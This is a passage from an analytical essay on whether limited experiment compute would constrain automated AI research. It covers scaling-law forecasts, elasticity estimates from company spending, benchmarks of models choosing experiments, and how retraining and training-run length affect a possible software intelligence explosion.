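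These three successes are a biased sample, though, because large gains are the easiest to notice in small runs. Companies probably also used much larger experiments to develop the versions in today's models. Tom Davidson, a co-author of the analysis of software intelligence explosions, has argued that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading company can now mean dozens or hundreds of H100 chips. A hundred H100s running for a week perform roughly 2 × 10^22 operations. Few universities could afford that, but it is less than a thousandth of 10^26. Josephson accepts that tests of this size are probably enough to identify promising ideas without constant frontier-scale runs. How accurately they predict the final result is still disputed.

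### How well small runs predicted large ones in 2026

Forecasters usually fit a *scaling law*, a formula for how loss falls as models and datasets grow:

loss = E + A/N^x + B/D^y

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. Forecasters estimate the other letters from small runs, then put in the large run's values of N and D.

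Small experiments can predict the results of large ones well when the training recipe is fixed. *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the public notes on a model from the open training project Marin, describes a forecast that Marin registered in advance. It predicted the final loss of a run of 10^23 operations to within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than the run itself. Registering the forecast in advance stops anyone from choosing the best-fitting formula afterwards. The method also seems to work outside language. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists forecast the losses of five particle-physics models to within 1%, at up to 113 times the compute of the largest run they had fitted.

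Choosing between two recipes takes more precision. Suppose loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05. A 1% error in loss is then equivalent to about 22% more or less compute, and a 0.2% error to about 4%. Josephson quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that frontier companies often find gains of about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold, and occasionally tenfold. A forecast with a 1% error could easily miss a 1.2-fold gain but would still detect a tenfold one. The problem is smaller if the forecasts for both recipes err in the same direction, because the errors then partly cancel.

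Lourie and colleagues tested one such choice, whether a transformer's normalisation should come before or after the main computation in each layer. The field had taken nearly three years to settle this question. Using models of 4 million to 134 million parameters, and as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs, they reached the accepted answer that it should come before. However, they knew the answer when they started, and their result depended partly on assuming that both designs had the same value of E. When they allowed the values to differ, the rejected design appeared to win eventually, at sizes beyond those they had tested. Estimates of E vary so much between samples that they advise against simply picking the design with the lowest extrapolated loss.

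Their method also doesn't cover changes to the data, including the filter. Two models with the same loss have much the same abilities if they were trained on the same data. This doesn't hold across datasets, so the team can't assume that a lower loss means a better model after changing the data. *InfoLaw* (2026) partly addresses this with a scaling law that accounts for data quality and repetition. The law was fitted to models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters, and it predicted losses for models of up to 7 billion and for data mixtures it had not been fitted to. At high compute, the traditional law predicted losses that were too low.

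Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss is not enough to predict what the model will be able to do. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that as loss falls smoothly, performance on individual tasks may rise, level off or get worse. They trained a neural network to predict accuracy on 66 tasks, and its average error was about 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard formula. That is useful for a general forecast, but many changes to a training recipe change accuracy by less than 2 points.

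### What agents could do with small runs

Making small experiments reliable takes patient work, which suits agents. Lourie and colleagues found no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. Few researchers search that thoroughly. The small runs need relatively little compute, since 1,024 runs with 34 million parameters use as much as one run with a billion. Ordinary software can launch the runs, but someone still has to check whether the search was thorough enough, notice when a curve has the wrong shape and find out why. Agents could do this for every idea waiting to be tested.

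They could also stop unpromising runs early. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models the first 20% of 682 real training runs, along with the settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. They scored each forecast from 0, for repeating the last observed value, to 1, for a perfect prediction. On smooth loss curves, the best model scored 0.66, barely ahead of the best curve-fitting program at 0.62. On the noisier curves of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, it led 0.43 to 0.13.

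Knowing what the code does helped most when the early curve didn't indicate which run would finish ahead. In one experiment, a change to the code took effect only after the first 20% of the run. Two leading models read a description of the change and correctly ranked all 36 pairs of runs, while picking whichever run was ahead got 46% right. On groups of pre-training runs, using a model's forecasts to choose which run to continue took 34–43% less training budget than continuing the runs that were ahead.

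However, no method that Zhao and colleagues tried could reliably predict which runs would fail. An agent can still save compute by stopping mediocre runs, but it can't yet reliably predict whether a run that looks healthy will stay that way. Stopping runs also saves less time than compute. If twenty runs go in parallel, stopping fifteen doesn't make the other five finish sooner, though it frees chips for the next test.

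### What happens when a team skips the wrong test

Suppose the team skips the filter's largest test, which would have taken three weeks and used 1% of the compute of a three-month final run. A month into the final run, the loss is clearly above the forecast. The team spends two weeks tracing the problem to the filter and then starts again, having lost about six weeks and a third of the final run's compute.

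Skipping the test is worthwhile if the chance of such a failure is below one half when only time matters, or below 3% when only compute matters. A company in a hurry with plenty of chips would therefore skip many more tests than one that is short of chips. Risks also add up across a recipe. If a company skips the test for twenty changes, and each has a 2% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is one in three.

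The filter might also do harm that nobody notices, because if the company never trains the old recipe at full size, it has nothing to compare the new model with. Something similar happened with the balance between model size and data. In 2020 an influential study led by Jared Kaplan, based largely on small models, recommended increasing the size of models much faster than the amount of training text. Lourie and colleagues say that developers consequently trained early language models on too little text. Those models had trained without any obvious fault. In 2022 another study, known as Chinchilla, found that model size and training text should grow at the same rate, and later work traced the disagreement to details that matter most in small models, such as which parameters to count. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the efficiency gain from correcting the balance at 3.7-fold by 2023, although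 they can't tell which rule each company had followed.

Small tests can also lead a team to abandon a good idea. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods do worse than older ones in small models but better in large ones. An agent that ranks ideas by their results in the smallest tests would discard these methods. To find them, it would have to measure how the gap between the new and old methods changes with model size, and keep ideas whose disadvantage shrinks as models grow.

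Agents will probably be able to skip middle-sized tests sooner than the final large one. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, an interactive page about a later stage of training, lets readers remove the largest of the small runs from a forecast. Doing so makes the predictions for larger runs worse, and after a few more removals the fit breaks down. A good forecast needs some runs reasonably close in size to the target, so a team would do better to replace several middle-sized tests with many tiny ones and keep one fairly large test as a check. If some ideas also need near-frontier experiments, the number of those experiments a company can run limits how many such ideas it can confirm, however well its agents forecast.

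### What scale dependence means for progress at fixed compute

If past gains came largely from running a few ideas on more chips, progress without more chips should be slower than the historical record suggests. Forethought's comparison of doubling times, 7 months against 13, gives a rough idea of how much slower. Ho thinks most models of a software intelligence explosion leave out this dependence on chips and so overstate what research effort achieves by itself. Agents could avoid this slowdown by finding methods that scale unusually well, or a great many that help at any size, but Ho suspects both are hard because people would otherwise have found more of them already.

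Better data might provide another way around the need for large experiments. *pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, compared improvements in model design with improvements in datasets between 2019 and 2025. On what the article calls a naive reading of the result, better data accounted for most of the progress in those years. Small experiments would understate the gain from any design change that helps more as compute grows, so they can't settle how much design and data each contributed at the frontier. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning, which has probably brought the largest recent improvement, also works better at scale, but has found no conclusive evidence.

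Scale dependence can also be a reason to expect more from automated research. The 13-month doubling time describes someone who stayed at 10^18 operations, whereas a company whose compute stopped growing today would stay at around 10^26. Forethought suggests that each new level of compute makes some improvements worth finding for the first time. Researchers have had years to search among the methods that work at 10^18 and very little time at 10^26, so automated researchers might find many improvements that people have missed, even without new chips.

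An idea whose advantage grows with compute would also deliver more of its gain at once if it were found late. The transformer was perhaps 77 times as efficient as an LSTM when it appeared in 2017, and its advantage grew as companies' compute did. Forethought thinks that if nobody had found it until 2026, even a badly built version might have been 100 times as efficient as an LSTM from the start. An agent that discovered a similar missed idea today could produce a much larger jump than the same discovery would have produced ten years ago.

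## Judging whether experiment compute stays the limit

Suppose agents can do everything the filter's developers do, and a company can run as many of them as it likes. They might come up with a thousand ideas for better filters in a day. But if the company's chips can run only ten medium-sized tests a month, most of those ideas will never be tested. A good idea could even wait longer than it did when people came up with the ideas, unless the agents are also better at choosing which to test.

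The strongest objection to the view that automated research would greatly speed up AI progress is that compute for experiments would still limit it. Tom Davidson tries to answer this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), where an imaginary sceptic says, "You need to actually run the experiments to know what works." The sceptic adds that careful planning gets more out of each experiment, but only up to a point. After that, the sceptic argues, progress on a fixed stock of chips slows down because researchers find the easy ideas first and each later one takes more experiments.

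### A formula for research

The disagreement is largely about the *elasticity of substitution*, a number that says how easily one input to research can replace another. Economists often use a formula in which this number is constant:

pace = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The pace is how fast the company's methods improve. K is experiment compute and L is research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it. All three are relative to today, so they start at 1. The weight α is how much compute matters compared with labour, and it equals compute's share of the research budget if the company spends its money well. The elasticity is σ, and ρ is σ rewritten in the form the formula uses.

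When σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), the Cobb–Douglas function that Kwa used for code. More labour always helps in this case, but by less and less. When σ is below 1, the pace has a limit that no amount of labour can exceed.

Take equal weights (α = 0.5), fixed compute (K = 1) and 900 times as much labour. At an elasticity of 0.83, ρ is −0.2. Since 900^−0.2 is about 0.26, the bracket comes to 0.63, and 0.63^−5 is about 10, so methods improve ten times as fast. With unlimited labour the second term vanishes, which leaves 0.5^−5, or 32. Other elasticities give very different results:

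| Elasticity (σ) | Pace with 10× labour | Pace with 100× labour | Pace with 900× labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | 30× | none |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 6× | 10× | 32× |
| 0.7 | 2.4× | 3.7× | 4.5× | 5× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× | 2× | 2× |

The elasticity matters much less for a tenfold increase in labour than for a 900-fold one. A company could therefore see substantial gains from its first agents and still be close to the limit of what adding more agents can achieve.

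The pace also depends on the weights. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate that compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending at leading companies. If α is two-thirds, 900 times the labour gives a pace of about 10 instead of 30 at an elasticity of 1. At an elasticity of 0.83, the pace is about 4, and the ceiling falls from 32 to below 8.

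These figures give the pace when the extra labour arrives. Whether the pace then rises or falls also depends on the returns to software research, meaning how much more effort it takes to keep improving the methods.

### What companies' spending reveals

People who doubt that a software intelligence explosion is possible have often used elasticities estimated for other industries. Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated 0.7 for American manufacturing. According to Davidson, economists' estimates range from about 0.45 to 0.87.

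Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should respond by buying far more compute per employee, while a company that needs the two in fixed proportions should change very little. If companies keep their costs as low as they can, then

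ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

where H is the number of employees, w is the average wage and r is the price of compute. An elasticity of 2 would mean that when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, companies use about 2% more compute per employee.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would make labour an excellent substitute for compute.

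They then repeated the analysis with near-frontier experiments as the input instead of raw compute:

near-frontier experiments = x × research compute / training compute

Here x allows for smaller tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full one, x is 1,000. This time the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour is useless without more experiments. The results differ because the largest training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. The price of a near-frontier experiment therefore rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, as if they couldn't use labour instead.

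The two results have opposite implications for a software intelligence explosion. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the quality of a company's algorithms, A, improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

F is research effort, which comes from the constant-elasticity formula, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent φ describes how existing progress affects further progress, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for work that is hard to divide among many researchers. Once AI can replace human researchers, better algorithms let the company run more of them on the same chips. Growth becomes explosive under these conditions:

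| Elasticity | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − α)λ > 1 |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |

An elasticity of 2.58 makes an explosion plausible, since the sum of φ and λ only has to exceed 1. With an elasticity near zero, chips limit research effort, so φ has to exceed 1 by itself. If φ did exceed 1, a fixed group of human researchers would also eventually produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

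However, they assume that x stays the same. If agents learn to predict the results of large experiments from ever smaller ones, x rises, and the company gets more useful experiments out of the same chips. The question about elasticity therefore includes whether small experiments can replace large ones.

The study's main weakness is that Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute the companies used for research. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and every year, so the number of near-frontier experiments, the input whose effect they wanted to measure, never changes in their data. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" if the real ratio changed a lot. The second equation explains 98% of the variation, but that isn't reassuring, because training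 compute appears on both sides of it.

The ratio is also in doubt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the other 90% to experiments. An error in the ratio would bias the elasticity only if the ratio was wrong by a different factor in different years.

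The higher estimate is fragile too. It falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. They describe such results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, where the condition for an explosion is much stricter. They also point out that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the elasticity, but the elasticity changed completely. In the 2026 paper they co-wrote with Cunningham, they call these findings "inconclusive". The result depends heavily on what counts as an experiment, and neither the higher nor the lower estimate is a safe basis for a forecast.

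### Could labour find a way around the chips?

Davidson thinks the elasticity in AI research is higher than in manufacturing. He first argues that the borrowed estimates are weak, because elasticity is hard to estimate even in manufacturing and the estimates usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold. Nobody has tested the formula over the hundredfold or thousandfold changes that automated research could bring. This is a good reason to distrust the estimates, but the true elasticity could as easily be lower as higher.

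He also points out that elasticities tend to be higher over longer periods. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that a sudden influx of workers at first lacks machines, but that firms later invent production methods that suit their new mix of labour and capital. Fast-thinking agents might reorganise AI research in days or weeks, where an industry would need decades. This seems partly right. Agents could quickly rewrite a company's software and procedures, but testing a new way of doing research takes several rounds of experiments.

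Most economic estimates also describe the effect of hiring more workers, whereas automated researchers could become smarter and faster as well. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would progress six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best. If better researchers are only equivalent to more labour, they face the same limit. They can raise that limit only if they learn more from each experiment, so how well they choose experiments matters a great deal.

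Davidson also replies that researchers need experiments, not compute itself. When a company's methods become twice as efficient, it can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, and their number doesn't rise because the frontier moves too. Davidson says that if this were right, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past ten years, and it hasn't. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments now than it could then.

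That is a serious but not decisive problem for the sceptic. A shortage slows progress only if it affects the scarcer input. Ten years ago AI companies had few researchers, who may have had more chances to run large experiments than they could use. Losing some of those chances would have slowed progress little then, but could slow it a lot once agents make labour abundant. Some of the progress also came from scale-dependent improvements, which kept helping because training runs grew.

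Some ways to improve AI may also need few large experiments, such as building better tools for existing models or training on data that the models generate themselves. Davidson argues that a company needs only one such route to work, so the sceptic is right only if compute limits all of them. But some of these routes may offer only limited gains. For example, Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a program already uses a chip at 50% of its theoretical efficiency, even a perfect programmer could only double its speed. They expect AI to help with some parts of model training more than others, so a burst of progress could stall, as Amdahl's law implies.

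Finally, Davidson finds the low ceilings hard to believe. With the manufacturing elasticity, an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only five or six times as fast. He thinks a ceiling below 10 times is implausible and doubts one below 30, because such researchers could shrink experiments, stop bad ones early, optimise every piece of code and have much better ideas. Nobody has observed such researchers, so this is a judgement, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could reasonably defend a low ceiling.

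His best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0, which means an elasticity of 0.83 to 1. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. He says the exact value of ρ within his range makes little difference early on, but with 900 times the labour, the pace is three times as fast at one end of the range as at the other.

### The slow company and the automated company

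A well-known thought experiment tries to avoid the formula by comparing three imaginary companies:

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a frontier company | Typical of a fast-growing frontier company | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

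Each company has 10 million chip-years in total. The automated company represents a normal company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. One calendar year therefore feels like 50 years to them, and their chips seem 50 times slower.

Most people expect the slow company to get very little done in its week, however many chips it has. The proponents of the thought experiment guess that the normal company would match the slow company's progress in a tenth of a year or less. The automated company has a similar advantage over the normal company as the normal company has over the slow one, so they expect it to progress at least ten times as fast as the normal company, and probably about twenty times. Anyone who expects a smaller speedup has to explain why adding labour would affect progress so much less than removing it.

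The constant-elasticity formula provides an explanation. The slow company has a fiftieth of the time and a fifth of the staff, so it has about 250 times less labour. With equal weights and an elasticity of 1, this makes progress 16 times slower, and 250 times more labour makes it 16 times faster. But with an elasticity of 0.83, the loss makes progress 33 times slower, while the gain makes it less than 8 times faster. Someone who assumes that the loss and the gain change progress by the same factor has already assumed an elasticity of about 1.

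Proponents reply that nobody knows which input is scarce today. Aliens who thought 50 times as slowly as people could run the same thought experiment, with a normal human company in place of the automated one. On this view, it would be a coincidence if extra labour stopped helping at exactly the human level. However, a sensible company divides its spending between staff and chips by adding whichever helps more, until the two are roughly balanced. If the elasticity is below 1, a large loss of labour from that balance hurts more than an equal gain helps.

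Proponents also note that the compute available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, so research is unlikely to work well only within a narrow range of ratios of compute to research labour. Sceptics answer that the number of near-frontier experiments did not grow with it.

Another objection is that the slow company seems helpless partly because today's methods don't suit it. It couldn't finish an ordinary pre-training run in a week. A company that had always worked under these conditions would have developed training runs that finish in a day and software that searches through settings automatically. It would still be slower than a normal company, but it is hard to say by how much. Today's methods don't suit the automated company either, and it might need time to learn to use its 200,000 researchers well.

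### What AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each employee, which makes 900 times as much labour. Most named the time needed to run experiments as the main limit. One said that the company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute.

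The researchers estimated how much faster they would have finished one of their own past projects, and how much faster AI would progress overall:

| Researcher | Own project | AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 1.5–3× |
| 2 | 2–10× | about 3× |
| 3 | 8–11×, possibly much more | 20× |
| 4 | 10× | 2.5–10× |
| 5 | no estimate | 3–10× |

The project estimates are directly relevant to the time between an idea and a model. The third researcher thought an eight-month project would have taken three or four weeks, while the first thought even 900 times the labour would have saved only a third of the time.

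They disagreed most about how much agents could get out of each experiment. Their estimates ranged from 5% to tenfold for the gain from running experiments at smaller scales, and from 5% to fivefold for the gain from eliminating bugs. Several expected small experiments to benefit most, because much of the time spent on a small experiment goes to writing the code, and researchers usually remove bugs before a large run.

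With equal weights, a threefold gain from 900 times the labour implies an elasticity of about 0.6, and a twentyfold gain implies about 0.93. The true values would be somewhat higher, because the researchers were estimating the pace of all AI progress, including the part that comes from larger training runs. Most of their answers still imply elasticities below Davidson's range. These answers are weak evidence against Davidson, because they were guesses by only five people from the interviewers' own professional networks, made before reasoning models existed.

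### Can models choose better experiments than people?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the best direct evidence that thinking can replace compute. It tests models on eight open-ended research problems in areas such as selecting pre-training data and fine-tuning models. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours and had to finish within 120 hours. The model being tested chose the experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote all the experiment code, ran each experiment from the model's description, and reported back.

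Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to attempt the same problems through the same coding agent. At least two experts worked on each problem, and the best attempt became the standard. If the best expert reached a score after 40 hours of chip time and a model reached it after 20, the model's *compute multiplier* was 2. Each attempt ran one experiment at a time on one chip, so the multiplier measures time saved on the same hardware.

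Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of the models' final solutions, however, has doubled only every 14.6 months throughout. The speed at which models reach a good result is therefore improving much faster than the best result they can reach, which suggests that they will shorten the testing of an idea sooner than they produce much better ideas.

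In the constant-elasticity formula, choosing experiments better has the same effect as adding compute. If a multiplier of 2.3 applied to all of a company's experiments, 900 times the labour would make progress about 20 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.83, instead of 10 times. At an elasticity of 0.5, progress would be 4.6 times as fast instead of twice as fast. An elasticity below 1 is therefore less of an obstacle if agents keep getting better at choosing experiments.

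Using one coding agent for everyone isolates the choice of experiments, but it doesn't show how well a model would do the whole job. A strong programmer might notice something in the code that suggests the next experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this with Opus 4.8, which scored 0.84 when a separate copy did the coding and 0.80 when it did both jobs. They didn't run this test with people. The experts had to give an AI written instructions and couldn't run the code themselves, which may have slowed them more than it slowed the models.

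The benchmark also supplied the problems and a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the multipliers of two older models roughly halved, but with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. Researchers at a frontier company often have no such score and have to work out what counts as an improvement.

The models also made a mistake that would waste a lot of compute in large experiments. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it could mistake luck for progress. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, but neither did any of the experts' submissions. The tasks may not have called for invention, in which case they can't show whether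 models are worse at it than people.

All of this took place on single chips, so it is unclear whether the multiplier would be as large for near-frontier experiments. Companies already plan their largest experiments carefully, which leaves less waste for a model to remove. But a team that can run only a few large experiments gains a lot from choosing them well.

### AI researchers need chips too

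A company has to run its AI researchers on chips it could have used for experiments, whereas the interviews assumed that the AI copies would come with their own compute. Jaffe and Sherburn paid an average of $282 for each attempt by Opus 5.5. At most $100 of that was for the 40 hours of chip time, so the AI agents cost more than the experiments. But in a test on a thousand chips, a day of an agent's thinking would add little to the total cost.

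Companies have already begun to shift compute towards AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't give the share itself, which may still be small.

The best division depends on the elasticity. Suppose a company could get 900 times its present labour by using a fifth of its research chips to run agents, and more or less labour in proportion. With equal weights, it would do best to divide its chips like this:

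| Elasticity | Best share of chips for agents | Resulting pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 34× |
| 0.83 | 20% | 8.5× |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 1.9× |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a company that used a fifth of its chips for agents would progress only 1.6 times as fast as before, because it would have cut its experiments by a fifth to get labour it couldn't use. Outsiders who knew how AI companies divide their research chips could therefore work out roughly what those companies believe about the elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues say there is almost no data on how companies divide their chips, and ask them to publish some.

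For now, experiment compute will probably remain the limit once labour is abundant, but progress could still be much faster than it is today. With 900 times the labour and the same stock of chips, about 3 to 20 times the present pace seems reasonable. I lean towards the lower half of that range because the agents use some of the chips and compute probably has more than half the weight in determining the pace. The best reason to expect a faster pace is that models are rapidly getting better at choosing experiments.

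### An experiment that could settle the elasticity

Cunningham and colleagues propose that an AI company give its teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute, then compare their progress. Random assignment would remove the biggest problem with the spending data, which is that companies choose both inputs for reasons outsiders can't see. The trial would be expensive with human staff, so they suggest using AI labour instead. The company could spend even less by asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

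Doubling the labour would reveal very little, though. With equal weights, it raises the pace by 41% at an elasticity of 1, 40% at 0.83 and 33% at 0.5. A manager couldn't tell these apart, and it would be hard to do so even with a careful trial. With 100 times the labour, the same elasticities multiply the pace by 10, 6 and 2. A company can't expand a team's staff that much, but it can give the team 100 times as many agents, or let each agent think for much longer between experiments.

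Jaffe and Sherburn ran a small trial of the second kind. They made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) or the current experiment had finished. It used chip time about 1.4 times as efficiently, but total cost rose by 53%. The 95% interval for the efficiency ratio ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

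A full trial would also have to vary the size of the model that teams try to improve. Some teams might work on a model trained with 10^22 operations and others on one trained with 10^25, all with the same compute for experiments. If extra agents helped only the teams with the smaller model, near-frontier experiments would be the input that matters, and the lower of Whitfill and Wu's estimates would be closer to the truth. If extra agents helped both groups equally, raw compute would be the better measure.

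Only a company that can afford very large training runs could carry out the second half of this trial. Ho and Whitfill, who also want to assign compute budgets at random, warn that testing whether an improvement works at the frontier takes enough compute for a frontier training run. The trial would also have to last long enough for the agents to reorganise their work around scarce chips. A shorter trial would measure how well they manage with methods designed for people.

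## Accounting for training runs, data collection and compute plans

A company with plenty of chips for experiments still has to train the model it plans to release. In the ten-month example, suppose the final training run takes three of the four months spent waiting for machines and schedules. Faster agents can't speed up that run, but the company can choose a shorter one, and better methods reduce how much capability the model loses as a result.

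### Trading a better model for a shorter run

If the filter's compute-equivalent gain is 3, the company can train for three months and get a model that would have taken nine months with the old filter. Or it can train for one month on the same chips and get the model it had planned two months early.

Magic, a company that wants to build coding agents, has used its efficiency both to save compute and to train a better model. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that it first matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open-weight *base model* (a model before post-training), with about a fiftieth of the training compute. It then trained a better model with ten times as much compute as its first run, for about $4 million. Magic estimates that DeepSeek's recipe would have needed more than $100 million to reach the same performance.

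Tom Davidson builds on this choice in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), where he examines how much retraining would slow a software intelligence explosion. He first ignores retraining. His rough median estimate is that, once AI does all the research, software efficiency must double five times before the pace of software progress doubles. The true number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

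Suppose each generation of AI requires a period of research and then a training run. To double the overall pace, both must take half as long. Five doublings of software efficiency produce AI good enough to do the research in half the time. They don't shorten the training run, because the company has used them to train better models with the same compute. A sixth doubling lets it train an equally good model with half the compute and therefore in half the time. The pace doubles after six efficiency doublings instead of five, so progress still accelerates, but the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

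The extra doubling matters more when progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If the pace of progress would have doubled after one software doubling, retraining raises the number of software doublings needed to two.

The calculation treats research and training as separate steps, although in practice research continues while a model trains. It also assumes that companies can keep dividing a run among many chips as runs get shorter. If they can't, retraining could delay progress much more.

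### A second model with a longer delay

Davidson also built a spreadsheet model, with less reassuring results. It starts when an AI able to do all AI research has just finished a 100-day training run. After that, half the compute goes to finding better algorithms and half to training the AI further. Better algorithms make each new day of training worth more, but they can't improve the 100 days already completed. The AI's total effective training therefore grows slowly at first, 1.6-fold in 60 days and 2.5-fold in 100, before reaching 13-fold by day 200.

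Each time the pace doubles, the next batch of doublings takes half as long, so in the model AI capabilities become infinite after a finite time. Real progress would run into some other limit first, but the time to infinity is a convenient measure of how long the explosion lasts:

| Software doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | First run of 100 days | First run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
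| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long after a 100-day run and about twice as long after a 30-day run.

The spreadsheet and the six-doublings calculation give different results because they rest on different assumptions about the period before AI takes over the research. In the spreadsheet, automation arrives suddenly. Software is already improving about ten times as fast as it did in 2025, but a training run still takes 100 days. In the other calculation, companies shorten their runs as progress speeds up. By the time progress was ten times as fast, a 100-day run would have shrunk to about ten days, so new methods would have much less old training to outweigh.

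The spreadsheet may be too optimistic about some insights. It lets the AI keep its old training, but a company that adopts a new architecture usually has to train a model from scratch. Davidson mentions that the researcher Ege Erdil has made a version that requires retraining.

### Run length in 2026

In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum commenter gw (2026) writes that outside estimates usually put the largest runs at three to four months. From public statements, gw also infers a gap of five to six months between two OpenAI base models, one code-named Spud from around March 2026 and the other behind GPT-6.2 Astra. When Davidson wrote his analysis, runs took about three months and frontier models came out one to two years apart. If gw is right, the run has gone from a small part of the cycle to at least half of it, because companies have done what the spreadsheet assumes and sped up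 the rest of the work without shortening their runs.

Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If that trend had continued, runs would now last more than seven months, roughly twice gw's figure. Either companies have stopped lengthening their runs or the two estimates measure different things.

There is a good reason for companies to stop. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* considers a company that needs a model by a certain date and has to decide when to start training. If it starts later, it gets better chips and methods but has less time to use them. Suppose chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate of g per year, and the company can't change either once the run begins. The total effective compute is then proportional to

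e^(gS) × (T − S)

where S is the start and T is the deadline. This is largest when the run lasts 1/g years. With methods improving threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, g is about 1.4, and the best length is 8.6 months.

Automated research would increase g. Keeping Epoch AI's figure for chips, the formula gives these lengths:

| Improvement in methods | Best run length |
|---|---|
| 3× a year | 8.6 months |
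| 10× a year | 4.6 months |
| 2× a month | 1.4 months |

The last row is roughly the pace in Davidson's spreadsheet. A company improving its methods that quickly would waste effort on a 100-day run, because the recipe would be out of date long before the run ended. So runs will probably get shorter as research speeds up, even if they haven't yet.

The time between model releases is already shorter than a training run. OpenAI and Anthropic each released three models in 2024, and in 2025 OpenAI released six and Anthropic seven, according to The Asia Business Daily's *New AI Models in Just Two Months...AI Race Accelerates*. 财闻's *中美AI模型开发周期缩短至1/3，平均44天* (2026) reports a study by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, which found that nine American and Chinese companies had updated their top models every 44 days on average since April 2026, a third of the earlier interval. 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了*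 (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, about two months apart. A company can keep up that pace with three-month runs if the runs overlap or if it releases several models built on the same base, so release dates are a poor guide to how long training takes.

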